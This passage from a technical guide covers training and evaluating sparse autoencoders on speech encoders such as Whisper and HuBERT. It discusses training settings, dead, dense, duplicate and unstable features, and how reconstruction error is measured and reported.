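| Sadov | Whisper large-v3, frames | 1,280 | over 36,000 | over 28 | set by L1 penalty |
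| Text-to-speech paper | speech generator, tokens | 1,280 | 4,096 | 3.2 | 32 |

The figures for Sadov's large SAE are lower bounds, taken from the highest feature number in the post.

The number of active features, given with the vector length, is more informative for comparing these SAEs than the percentage of features that are zero. Mariotte and colleagues trained six SAEs per layer, with sparsity levels from 75% to 99%. At 99%, 20 of the 2,048 features are active. Aparin and colleagues' SAEs are also about 99% sparse, but they have 50 active features out of 6,144.

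In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, a classifier for singing technique kept its accuracy on AST's features down to about 100 active features and dropped sharply only at 20. This suggests that a classification task can tolerate a small $k$ even as reconstruction gets worse. The SAEs for WavLM had their lowest error at 85% sparsity, with 307 active features, which looks like a training problem because an SAE allowed 512 should be able to do at least as well. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since the training set was only part of ten hours of singing, reduced to one vector per recording.

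Wang and colleagues' first study tested four widths with each of four values of $k$, set at 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the vector length. Width again had no consistent effect. For EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second with $k$ at 10%, an accent classifier lost 9, 7, 12 and 7 points at expansion factors of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

For their second study they fixed the factor at 10 and $k$ at 10%, because the earlier results had largely levelled off around those values. The loss of 12 points shows that EnCodec's results had not levelled off. The earlier results also came from averages, not frames, so I would not treat the choice as evidence for a particular $k$ on Whisper.

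### Normalising the inputs

Aparin and colleagues scaled their input activations to unit norm to stabilize training and allow comparisons between layers. Without this scaling, if one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold, so the same $\lambda$ produces a much denser SAE. TopK avoids this problem because it ranks values within each frame. BatchTopK ranks them across frames, so a frame whose vector is three times as long has feature values about three times as large and gets more of the batch's active features.

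Scaling each frame to unit norm also stops rare extreme frames from dominating the loss, but it cannot help when every frame has a large component in the same direction. For that case, Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the SAE's output. At the same sparsity, this reduced the error on the rest of the vector by 33.9% in the most affected language model and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others they tested.

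"Unit norm" can mean dividing each vector by its own length or dividing all of them by one average length. Aparin and colleagues' wording suggests the first, but that is hard to reconcile with the average values of about 3 to 6 they report for a cluster of music features in Whisper. If the inputs and the decoder directions both had length 1, one such feature would contribute a vector several times as long as the input, and other features would have to cancel most of it. Perhaps the decoder directions don't have length 1, or the scaling used an average. Anyone using the released SAEs can test both versions on a few recordings to see which gives the lower error.

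Substitution has to reverse the scaling. If all frames were scaled by one constant, this takes a single multiplication. If each frame was scaled by its own length, the program must store that length and multiply the reconstruction by it, which gives the reconstruction correct information that the SAE didn't have to encode.

### The training recipe

Aparin and colleagues' recipe for each SAE is as follows:

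- Adam (a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight), with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$
- a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, constant for 160,000 steps and then falling linearly to zero over the last 40,000
- 2,500 vectors per step for 200,000 steps
- a linear warm-up of the "sparsity coefficient" over the first 10,000 steps
- squared error as the only loss

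The warm-up is puzzling because an SAE trained with BatchTopK on squared error alone has no sparsity coefficient to warm up. The line may describe the JumpReLU runs, or it may mean that $k$ started high and fell to 50. Their repository leaves out the training code that would show which is right. The second reading is reasonable, since lowering $k$ gradually lets more features receive gradient updates early in training.

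Learning rates elsewhere range over a factor of 100. Mariotte and colleagues used $10^{-3}$ with batches of 32, and Wang and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ in both studies. The text-to-speech SAE used $10^{-4}$ with 16,384 tokens per step for 30,000 steps. That is 492 million tokens in total, close to Aparin and colleagues' 500 million. Its researchers also reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each step and kept a running average of the weights. Bussmann and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with batches of 4,096. The batch sizes and input scales differ too much to identify a best rate from these figures, but the three large frame-level or token-level runs all used rates between $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

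An SAE with $m$ features for vectors of length $d$ has two matrices of $md$ weights and two sets of biases:

$$2md + m + d.$$

An SAE for Whisper small with an expansion factor of 8 has $2 \times 6{,}144 \times 768 + 6{,}144 + 768 = 9{,}444{,}096$ parameters, which take up 38 megabytes at four bytes each. A single transformer layer in the encoder has fewer parameters, about 7 million. The SAE has 26 million parameters for large-v3 at the same expansion factor, and 38 million for Whisper small at an expansion factor of 32.

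By a rough count of arithmetic operations, training the 6,144-feature SAE on a frame takes about a quarter as much computation as running the Whisper small encoder on it, so training a few SAEs of this width on the same stream of activations adds relatively little computation. Training the 24,576-feature SAE takes about as much as running the encoder.

### Scaling results from language models

GPT-2 Small uses vectors of 768 numbers, as Whisper small does. In 2024, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 features (expansion factors of 4 to 32), using a billion tokens each. BatchTopK largely kept its advantage over TopK across these widths. No comparable series exists for a speech encoder, where the published frame-level comparison has only two widths.

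Language-model dictionaries have also been much larger than these. Sadov quotes a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues that mentions one with 34 million features, 12 million of them still active. Nobody appears to have published a speech SAE with even 100,000 features, so it is unknown whether error on speech would fall steadily with width or stay flat, as it did between 8 and 32. Sounds in speech may vary less than topics in text, which would make a flat result more likely, but music and environmental sound complicate that argument.

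Two findings from Delisle and Tan in November 2026 also still need to be tested on speech: the small L1 penalty added to TopK, and the removal of a dominant direction before training. Both are easy to try.

### A starting configuration and a small sweep

For one layer of Whisper small or HuBERT base, a reasonable starting point is:

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | BatchTopK, with a saved threshold for inference |
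| Features | 6,144 |
| Average active features | 50, measured on speech frames |
| Inputs | each vector scaled to length 1, with its original length stored |
| Decoder directions | reset to length 1 after each step |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Batch | 2,500 shuffled frames |
| Warm-up | $k$ falls from 200 to 50 over the first 5% of steps |
| Decay | linear to zero over the last 20% of steps |

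The warm-up and decay are percentages because many projects will be smaller. A hundred hours of audio gives 18 million frames, or 7,200 steps for one pass, so a warm-up of 10,000 steps would not finish within that pass.

Five SAEs cover the main uncertainties, and they can all train on the same stream:

1. Train BatchTopK with 6,144 features and $k$ of 25, 50 and 100. Compare the error on speech frames, then the word error rate under substitution, and take the smallest $k$ beyond which the transcripts stop improving.
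2. Train one with 24,576 features and $k = 50$. Keep the narrow dictionary unless the wide one has clearly lower error or a better feature for the sound of interest. If the wide one does worse, try half and double the learning rate before rejecting it.
3. Train TopK with 6,144 features and $k = 50$. Before comparing it with BatchTopK, check that both have about the same number of active features on speech. If BatchTopK uses 70 there, its lower error says little about the rule.

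If the first principal component of the layer holds more than about 90% of the variance, add a sixth SAE with that component removed.

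## Finding dead, dense, duplicate and unstable features

A dictionary of 6,144 features may contain far fewer useful ones. Dead features never fire, and dense features fire on so many frames that it is hard to tell what they respond to. Duplicate features nearly repeat another feature, and unstable features do not reappear when training starts from different random weights. Reconstruction error can be low despite any of these faults, so each needs its own check.

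### Dead features

A feature counts as dead if it stays at zero throughout a chosen number of frames, so the number of dead features found depends on that choice. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a window of 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) tests trained SAEs on 100,000 examples. At 50 frames a second, the first window is about 56 hours of audio and the second is about 33 minutes.

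Finding dead features in a speech model may well take more than 100,000 frames. Simon and colleagues found that dead counts levelled off at about 100,000 examples, but they tested language, vision, protein and genomic models. In speech, sounds last for several frames, so a feature's firings tend to be clustered, and a short test is more likely to miss them all. If a feature fires on one frame in 100,000 and its firings are independent, it has a 37% chance of not firing in 100,000 frames and almost no chance of not firing in a million. If it fires for ten frames at a time, those chances rise to 90% and 37%.

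A feature for guitar chords will look dead on audiobooks, so the test set should have the same mix of sounds as the training data, with separate counts for each type of sound. Features can also look dead because they fire rarely. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, reports more dead features in BatchTopK SAEs when few features can be active at once, but these features did still fire, just too rarely to appear in the measurement window.

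#### Why features die

A feature at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error gives its encoder weights no gradient. If it is at zero on every frame, its weights never change. Simon and colleagues show that many features are in this state before training begins, because of the average activation vector $\mu$. A feature with encoder weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

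and the first term is the same on every frame. Suppose one number in the vector is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on that number contributes −10 every time, and the feature never fires. A weight of +0.01 makes it fire on everything.

The severity depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For a freshly initialised SAE and 100,000 test examples, Simon and colleagues derive the share of features that never rise above zero as $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under TopK, a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest at least once. The share that never does is about $\Phi(t - 4.26/\gamma)$, with $t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/m)$ for $m$ features. With 6,144 features and $k = 50$, $t$ is 2.40, which gives:

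| γ | Never above zero | Never among the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |

The last column includes the features that never rise above zero. It is only a rough guide for BatchTopK, which ranks values across a whole batch. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second. None of the models was a speech encoder, but measuring $\gamma$ on one takes minutes.

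Many of these features revive during training. In artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, features that were dead only because they ranked too low revived as the dominant features shrank, within about 200,000 steps, which is the full length of the AudioSAE training run. Features stuck below zero took much longer, because their recovery depended on the bias that the SAE subtracts from $x$ before encoding, which was slow to learn the mean. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Aparin and colleagues' encoder formula has no such bias. If their code matches the formula, a feature that starts below zero on every frame can never recover.

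#### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to subtract the mean activation before training, or equivalently to initialise the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input to that mean. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues ended with about 75% dead features without centring and almost none with it. A centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Scaling each vector to length 1 does not remove the mean, so a speech SAE that uses this scaling should still have the mean of the scaled vectors subtracted.

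Centring alone may not prevent dead features when the activations vary in only a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were dead at the start even with centring. Rescaling all components to equal variance solved the problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports a similar link between low-dimensional activations and dead features in language models, and proposes initialising the features inside the subspace where the activations vary.

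The auxiliary loss gives dead features some of the remaining error to explain. Gao and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the SAE normally and record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Among the features currently flagged as dead, take the 512 with the largest values before the TopK step.
3. Decode those features alone to get $\hat{e}$, an estimate of the error.
4. Add $\frac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the training loss.

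The dead features then receive a gradient towards the part of the activation that the live ones fail to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues also initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both measures, 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% in runs without any remedy. For smaller dictionaries, *SynthSAEBench* follows a rule that sets the number of features in step 2 to half the vector length (384 for Whisper small) and reduces the loss when fewer features than that are dead.

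This loss can't revive a feature whose pre-activation is below zero on every frame, because it applies ReLU first. On ESM3, it reduced the share of dead features to about 25% and then stalled. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that it also works more slowly in sparser SAEs, so an SAE with $k = 25$ may need a longer run than one with $k = 100$.

Resampling periodically replaces each dead feature's weights during training with new ones that point towards inputs with a high reconstruction error. It doesn't rely on a gradient, so it can move features that the auxiliary loss misses. With speech, it is worth listening to the high-error frames first, because many of the new features could otherwise end up representing clicks or damaged files.

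#### Dead features in speech SAEs

Aparin and colleagues used no auxiliary loss. They count a feature as alive if it fires at least once in $N$ training steps, but do not state $N$. A dictionary 32 times the vector length had a smaller share of live features than one 8 times the vector length, but more live features in total. Their lower bound of 1,536 live features, twice the vector length, is weak because it would allow 75% of the smaller dictionary and 94% of the larger one to be dead.

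Sadov's TopK SAE for Whisper tiny had many dead features despite the auxiliary loss. A large activation mean would explain them, but nobody has measured the mean of those activations, and untuned settings are also a plausible cause.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* found no dead features in its text-to-speech SAE, using a one-million-token criterion. Training combined an auxiliary loss, weighted at 0.1, with a second penalty that discourages uneven use of the dictionary. The dictionary was also fairly narrow, which may partly explain the result.

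The clearest failure is the EnCodec SAE that Aparin and colleagues abandoned. It had about as many live features as EnCodec's vectors have dimensions, which is 128. At an expansion factor of 8, the SAE would have had 1,024 features, so about seven in eight would have been dead.

This may reflect the settings as much as EnCodec itself. If the team kept $k = 50$, each frame could use up to 50 features, or 39% of the vector length, and Gao and colleagues found that features become dense as $k$ approaches that length. Some evidence does point to the codec. Among the SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on recording averages, the one for EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second used its dictionary much less evenly than those for other codecs, even with $k$ set to just 7. Neither group reports trying centring or rescaling.

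### Dense features

The basic tool for finding dense features is a histogram of activation frequency, the share of frames on which each feature fires, with a logarithmic horizontal axis. With 6,144 features and an average of 50 active, the mean frequency is 0.8%, so a linear axis with bars 1% wide would put most features in the first bar. A logarithmic axis separates a feature that fires on one frame in 100,000 from one that fires on one in 200. Dead features need a separate bar because their frequency is zero, which has no logarithm.

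The firing frequencies of all features add up to the average L0. If an average of 50 features are active per frame, twenty features that each fire on half the frames account for 10 of them, leaving 40 for all other features.

#### Frequency per frame and per recording

Counting the recordings in which a feature fires at least once can give a very different figure, as three invented features in 100 recordings of 500 frames show:

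| Feature | Where it fires | Per frame | Per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "s" sound | 15 frames of every recording | 3% | 100% |
| Electrical hum | every frame of 3 recordings | 3% | 3% |
| Loudness | 450 frames of every recording | 90% | 100% |

The "s" feature appears in every recording but fires on few frames. The hum feature fires on the same fraction of frames overall, but only in three recordings. Only the loudness feature fires on a large fraction of frames, which is the kind of density that matters for a frame-level SAE.

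Aparin and colleagues plotted how often features fired per frame and per recording for layers 6 and 7 of Whisper and HuBERT. Most features fired in less than 10% of frames, and the maximum was around 50%. The share of recordings in which a feature fired ranged from 0 to 100%. In HuBERT, even features that fired in nearly every recording tended to have low average values when active, about 0.4 to 1.0. A cut-off on recording frequency would have removed many features that are inactive in most frames.

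#### Fault or signal?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. That threshold is too low for speech. If pauses make up 15% of the frames, a perfect pause detector would exceed it, and a feature for voiced sounds would fire far more often.

Their main experiment tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the language model. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model's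 activations.

Many of the dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around an average. For loudness, one feature could cover frames louder than average and the other quieter frames, so one or the other would fire on almost every frame. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two features' encoder weights by that of their decoder directions. Opposite features score close to 1, because both similarities are close to −1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9.

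Some dense features tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others followed parts of speech or the first principal component. Removing one direction changed how uncertain Gemma's predictions were, so at least some dense features carry signals that the model uses. Other dense features were hard to interpret. Features that seemed to track the current topic represented different topics in different texts.

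The work on dead features suggests that some dense features may do little more than add a constant, because their weights align with a large activation mean and they fire on every input from the start. The spread of a feature's values helps to identify these. A feature that stays near 5 on every frame probably represents the mean, and centring should remove it, whereas one that ranges from 0 to 10 as the speaker gets louder carries information.

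Nobody appears to have repeated the removal experiment on a speech encoder. Loudness, silence and position in the window are the obvious properties to check dense features against. Sadov found a feature in Whisper large-v3 for noise at the start of a recording, and padding can also produce dense features if the training data includes it. For each dense feature, one can project the activation vectors onto its decoder direction and compute the rank correlation of the result with the frame's energy and with its position. Sun and colleagues used this kind of projection because the feature value itself is zero for part of the range, and they set the cut-off at a correlation of 0.4.

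A dense feature with a clear correlate should be labelled and kept in the SAE, because density alone is a poor reason to discard a feature. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often features fired and how interpretable they were, though some of the most interpretable features fired rarely.

Dense features get in the way of searches for a specific sound, since they fire on every example of it. Comparing matched recordings avoids this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* scores each feature by the share of emotional recordings in which it fires, minus the same share for neutral recordings with matching text and voice. A feature that always fires scores zero. The six features chosen for anger all scored 1, meaning they fired in every angry recording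 and in none of the neutral ones.

### Duplicate features

Two features are duplicates if they fire on nearly the same frames. Aparin and colleagues measure this with intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of frames on which both fire}}{\text{number of frames on which at least one fires}}.$$

They count a pair of features as duplicates if the IoU is above 0.5. Suppose one feature fires on 1,000 frames, another on 800, and both on 650. Together the two features cover 1,150 frames, so the IoU is 650/1,150, or 0.57, and the pair counts as duplicates. If the second feature fires on only 400 frames, all among the first one's 1,000, the IoU is 0.4, so this test can miss a narrow feature nested inside a broad one.

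Independent features rarely overlap enough by chance to look like duplicates. If two of them each fire on a share $p$ of frames, their expected IoU is about $p/(2-p)$, which exceeds 0.5 only when both fire on more than two thirds of frames. Very rare features are riskier, because two features that fired only during the same cough can match perfectly. Requiring a minimum of, say, 20 separate firings per feature would guard against that.

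These are the shares of all 6,144 features that have at least one duplicate in the same SAE:

| Encoder and test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, LibriSpeech | 13% | 12% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| Whisper small, music | 22% | 22% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| HuBERT base, LibriSpeech | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

On LibriSpeech, 793 Whisper features have a duplicate at layer 1 and 230 at layer 12. HuBERT's counts are lowest in its early layers. Aparin and colleagues also applied the measure to published SAEs for Gemma, where 17–48% of features had a duplicate, depending on the layer. Compared with those SAEs, the late layers of both speech encoders have little redundancy.

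At layer 1, the same Whisper SAE has 793 features with duplicates on speech and 1,368 on music. Two features can match on one kind of audio but not on another, so the test should cover every kind of audio the SAE will be used on. If the test clips were padded to 30 seconds, features that fire throughout the padding would also match one another. That might explain some of Whisper's high counts in early layers, but we can't tell from the published figures.

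IoU also does not measure what the features contribute to the reconstruction. Two features that fire together but have perpendicular decoder directions are not redundant, because each adds something different. Checking the cosine similarity of the decoder directions as well separates these pairs from true duplicates. It also finds the opposite pairs described above, whose IoU is close to zero because they rarely fire on the same frame.

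True copies do little harm to reconstruction, but they can make experiments misleading. For example, deleting a "th" feature may leave the transcript unchanged because a copy still fires. Deleting or amplifying all the copies together is safer. If there are many copies, a narrower dictionary is worth trying.

### Unstable features

A feature is unstable if a second training run, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights, does not produce a matching feature. To match features between the two SAEs, Aparin and colleagues again require an IoU above 0.5, and they call the number of matched features the coverage. The table gives their counts as shares of all 6,144 features. FSD50K is a collection of everyday sounds.

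| Comparison | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds | LibriSpeech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| HuBERT, two seeds | FSD50K | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| HuBERT, two seeds | music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| HuBERT, halfway and final | LibriSpeech | 25% | 41% | 59% | 82% | 71% |
| Whisper, halfway and final | LibriSpeech | 21% | 32% | 26% | 61% | 76% |

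The paper's abstract states that over 50% of features are consistent across random seeds. That is true in only three of the 15 two-seed results: layers 10 and 12 on LibriSpeech, and layer 10 on music. At layer 1, over 90% of features have no match.

All the two-seed results are for HuBERT. For Whisper, the paper compares the final SAE with a checkpoint from halfway through training, after 100,000 steps. This is an easier test because the two share their starting weights and half their training. HuBERT's coverage at layer 12 is 71% on the easier test and 51% with a new seed. Whisper's coverage is 76% on the easier test, which isn't enough to conclude that more than half of its features would reappear with a new seed.

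Some of the low figures may understate coverage, because the denominator includes dead features and features that are silent on the test audio, neither of which can match anything. If 1,500 of HuBERT's layer 12 features never fired on LibriSpeech, coverage among the rest would be 68%. The FSD50K sample has only 25 minutes of audio, so more features are likely to be silent there. A fair report gives coverage both for all features and for only those that fired.

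A timing shift can also prevent similar features from matching. Suppose features in two SAEs detect the same consonant and fire for four frames each time, but one starts two frames later. They share two of six frames, an IoU of 0.33, and count as different. Allowing a tolerance of one or two frames would show how many mismatches are only shifts of 20 or 40 milliseconds.

The reason HuBERT's first layer does so badly is unknown. The layer may have a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in language models. If so, their small L1 penalty would be worth trying.

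Aparin and colleagues used the same measure to compare layers and models. On LibriSpeech, 44% of Whisper's layer 10 features had a match at layer 12, but only 10% of its layer 7 features had one at layer 10. In HuBERT, the figures were 24% and 7%. Between HuBERT and Whisper, coverage never exceeded 3%. The low coverage means little at layer 1, where even two HuBERT SAEs barely match each other. At layer 12, the gap between 51% and 3% is large enough to suggest that the encoders organise speech differently. However, a small difference in timing between the encoders would also lower the score.

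Anyone claiming that an encoder has a feature for some sound should train at least two SAEs with different seeds. The claim is much safer if the feature has a match in the second SAE. If it has no match, searching the second SAE with labelled examples of the sound may still find a feature that detects the sound equally well but fires on somewhat different frames. If that search also fails, the original feature may still help describe what the first SAE learned, but it is weak evidence about the encoder.

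## Measuring reconstruction error

Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation vector an SAE's dictionary misses. If the dictionary misses much of it, even a feature that reappears in every training run is of limited use. Papers report reconstruction error in several forms, and the same SAE can look excellent in one and mediocre in another.

### Four measures on one example

Let $x_t$ be the activation vector of frame $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ its reconstruction and $\mu$ the mean activation vector of the test frames.

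- Squared error is $\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$, averaged over frames. Some programs also divide by the number of coordinates, which makes the result 768 times smaller for Whisper small.
- Normalised reconstruction error divides the total squared error by the error of always predicting the mean:

$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

- Explained variance is 1 minus the normalised error.
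- Cosine similarity is $x_t \cdot \hat{x}_t / (\lVert x_t \rVert \lVert \hat{x}_t \rVert)$, averaged over frames. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths.

Here are four frames with two numbers each. Their mean is (10, 3).

| Frame | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 1) | (9, 1) | 1 | 8 | 0.9999 |
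| 2 | (8, 5) | (8, 4) | 1 | 8 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | (12, 1) | (12, 2) | 1 | 8 | 0.9966 |
| 4 | (12, 5) | (11, 5) | 1 | 8 | 0.9995 |

The average squared error is 1. The normalised error is 4/32, or 0.125, so the explained variance is 87.5%. The average cosine similarity is 0.998, but an SAE that returned (10, 3) for every frame would still reach 0.981, with an explained variance of zero. Cosine similarity is a weak test when the mean is large compared with the variation around it, because all the vectors then point in roughly the same direction.

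The definition of "relative error" also needs checking. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on language models, defines it as $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, without squaring or subtracting the mean. This gives 0.10 on the four frames, which is close to 0.125 only by coincidence. Always predicting the mean would score 0.28 on this measure, but 1 on the normalised error. Squaring the lengths without subtracting the mean gives 4/468, which someone could report as 99% explained.

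Unlike the other three measures, squared error also depends on the scale of the activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure for this reason. Explained variance is also a sensible choice for speech, as long as a paper states which frames the calculation covers and which mean it subtracts.

### How a low error can mislead

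Many SAEs train on vectors scaled to length 1. Suppose a sound gets louder and its vector grows from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Both vectors become (0.6, 0.8) after scaling, so the SAE receives the same input for both and its error can't reflect the difference in length. Multiplying the output by the stored length afterwards doesn't fix this, because the SAE never encoded the length.

Scaling vectors to length 1 also makes errors look smaller than they are. If the mean of the scaled vectors has length 0.9, always predicting that mean gives a squared error of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. An SAE with a squared error of 0.05 therefore leaves 0.05/0.19 = 26% of the variance unexplained, not 5%.

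A few high-variance coordinates can hide poor reconstruction everywhere else. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and each of the others has a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduced the large coordinate and replaced the rest with their means would explain 93% of the total variance, but the median of the explained variances computed for each coordinate would be zero. If the large variation runs along a direction that isn't a single coordinate, measuring the error again after removing the first principal component would reveal the problem.

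Rare sounds have little effect on the average error. If an SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation on a consonant that fills 1% of the frames, this would add only about 0.01 to the normalised error. Plotting the error separately for each phoneme is an easy way to find such failures.

### Speech, silence and padding

Besides lowering the average error, padding frames can lower the normalised error in a less obvious way, by increasing the number it divides by. In this invented example, speech fills 40% of the frames:

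| Frames | Share | Squared error | Variance around own mean | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 40% | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Recorded silence | 10% | 6 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Padding | 50% | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| All frames | 100% | 9.6 | 96 | 0.10 |

The error on speech is twice the overall error of 0.10, which looks good on its own. No group has an error below 0.10, so the overall figure isn't a weighted average of the three group errors above it.

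The reason is in the variance column, where the variances within the groups average 54. The remaining 42 of the total variance comes from the distance between the groups' means, because speech, silence and padding lie in different parts of the space. An SAE can account for most of that distance just by distinguishing speech from padding, so doing this tells a user little about how well it represents speech sounds.

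A paper should therefore report the error separately for each of the three groups, as with L0, and measure each group's error against that group's own mean. It can also report the overall error.

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) set a precedent in speech generation with *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the language model inside CosyVoice3, where text and speech tokens share one residual stream, and measured explained variance for each token type against that type's own mean. Overall explained variance was 0.97 to 0.99 in layers 0 to 8 and fell to 0.82 at layer 20, where speech tokens scored 0.08 lower than text tokens. At layer 4, speech tokens scored higher, with 0.992 compared to 0.986 for text. Because the gap varies with depth, a breakdown for one layer of Whisper would not show how the error is distributed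 in the others.

### Published error figures

Few audio papers give an error that another group could compare with its own.

| Source | What the SAE reconstructs | Reported error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper and HuBERT frames, scaled to unit norm | normalised error, plotted as curves | 25 to 200 on average |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* | recording averages from four encoders | squared error, not normalised | 20 to 512 |
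| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | speech generator tokens, centred and scaled to unit norm | 0.129, normalised | 32 |
| Koriagin and colleagues | CosyVoice3 tokens | explained variance of 0.82 at layer 20 | 50 on average |

Aparin and colleagues plotted normalised error against L0 at layer 12 and found that the error falls as L0 rises. The text gives no values for these curves, so anyone who wants a precise figure for the released SAEs has to measure it. It is also unclear whether "normalised" refers to the scaled inputs or to division by the variance. The curves are still useful for comparing settings within the study. The number of live features correlated only weakly with the error, so a low error is not evidence that most of the dictionary is in use.

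*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* found that error rose with sparsity for most of the SAEs. Errors were about ten times higher for AST, which takes spectrogram patches as input, than for HuBERT, WavLM and MERT, which take the waveform. Mariotte and colleagues suggest that the form of the audio input partly explains this gap. A simpler possible explanation is that AST's activation vectors are longer, since vectors about 3.2 times as long give ten times the squared error at the same relative accuracy. Dividing each error by the variance of that layer's vectors would test this. Without that step, readers can use the curves to compare sparsity levels within one layer, but not to rank the encoders.

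The text-to-speech SAE's error of 0.129 means that it explains about 87% of the variance, if the mean of the scaled vectors is close to zero. The SAE at layer 20 of CosyVoice3 leaves 0.18 unexplained. Both SAEs reconstruct activations from language models that generate speech, but these figures don't show which SAE is better. The text-to-speech SAE's vectors were scaled to remove differences in length, and its training data was synthetic speech built from only 400 texts. CosyVoice3's SAEs were trained on recorded speech and used 50 active features from a dictionary of 16,384.

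None of these numbers can serve as a target for a Whisper SAE. A more useful reference is a baseline on the same frames, such as a principal component analysis that keeps 50 components. It stores as many numbers per frame as an SAE with 50 active features, although the SAE can use a different 50 features for each frame.

### What survives in the sparse code

Reconstruction error treats all variation as equally important, so a probe for a known property is a useful second check. It can run on the feature values or on the reconstructed vectors.

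In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, probes for singing technique did about as well on the feature values as on the original averages over most of the sparsity range. AST's accuracy fell sharply only at 99% sparsity, although reconstruction had worsened well before that. AST had the highest probe accuracy of the four encoders despite having the largest squared error.

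Aparin and colleagues instead tested the reconstructed vectors by training classifiers for gender, clean or noisy speech, five accents and five emotions. Using the full SAE's reconstructions did not lower accuracy on any of the four tasks, and emotion recognition may even have improved. If it did, the SAE probably removed variation that had made the classifier overfit, since these classifiers had no penalty on their weights. The SAE can't add information about emotion, because it computes its output from the original vector alone.

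These tests are lenient in two ways. The labels describe whole recordings, so a classifier can draw on hundreds of frames. If the errors on 500 frames were independent, averaging the frames would cut the squared error by a factor of 500. Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, but some will still cancel. The researchers also trained new classifiers on the reconstructions, and these can adapt to a consistent distortion. Whisper's decoder can't do that when it receives reconstructions in a substitution test. A stricter check is to train a phoneme probe on single frames of the original activations, freeze it, and run it on the reconstructions.

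Probes that use every feature also need a baseline. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) compares SAE features with principal components and random directions in six voice-cloning systems. With all features available, principal components and even random directions predicted 55 automatically measured properties, such as pitch and energy, better on average than SAE features did. High accuracy from a full dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its individual features are meaningful.

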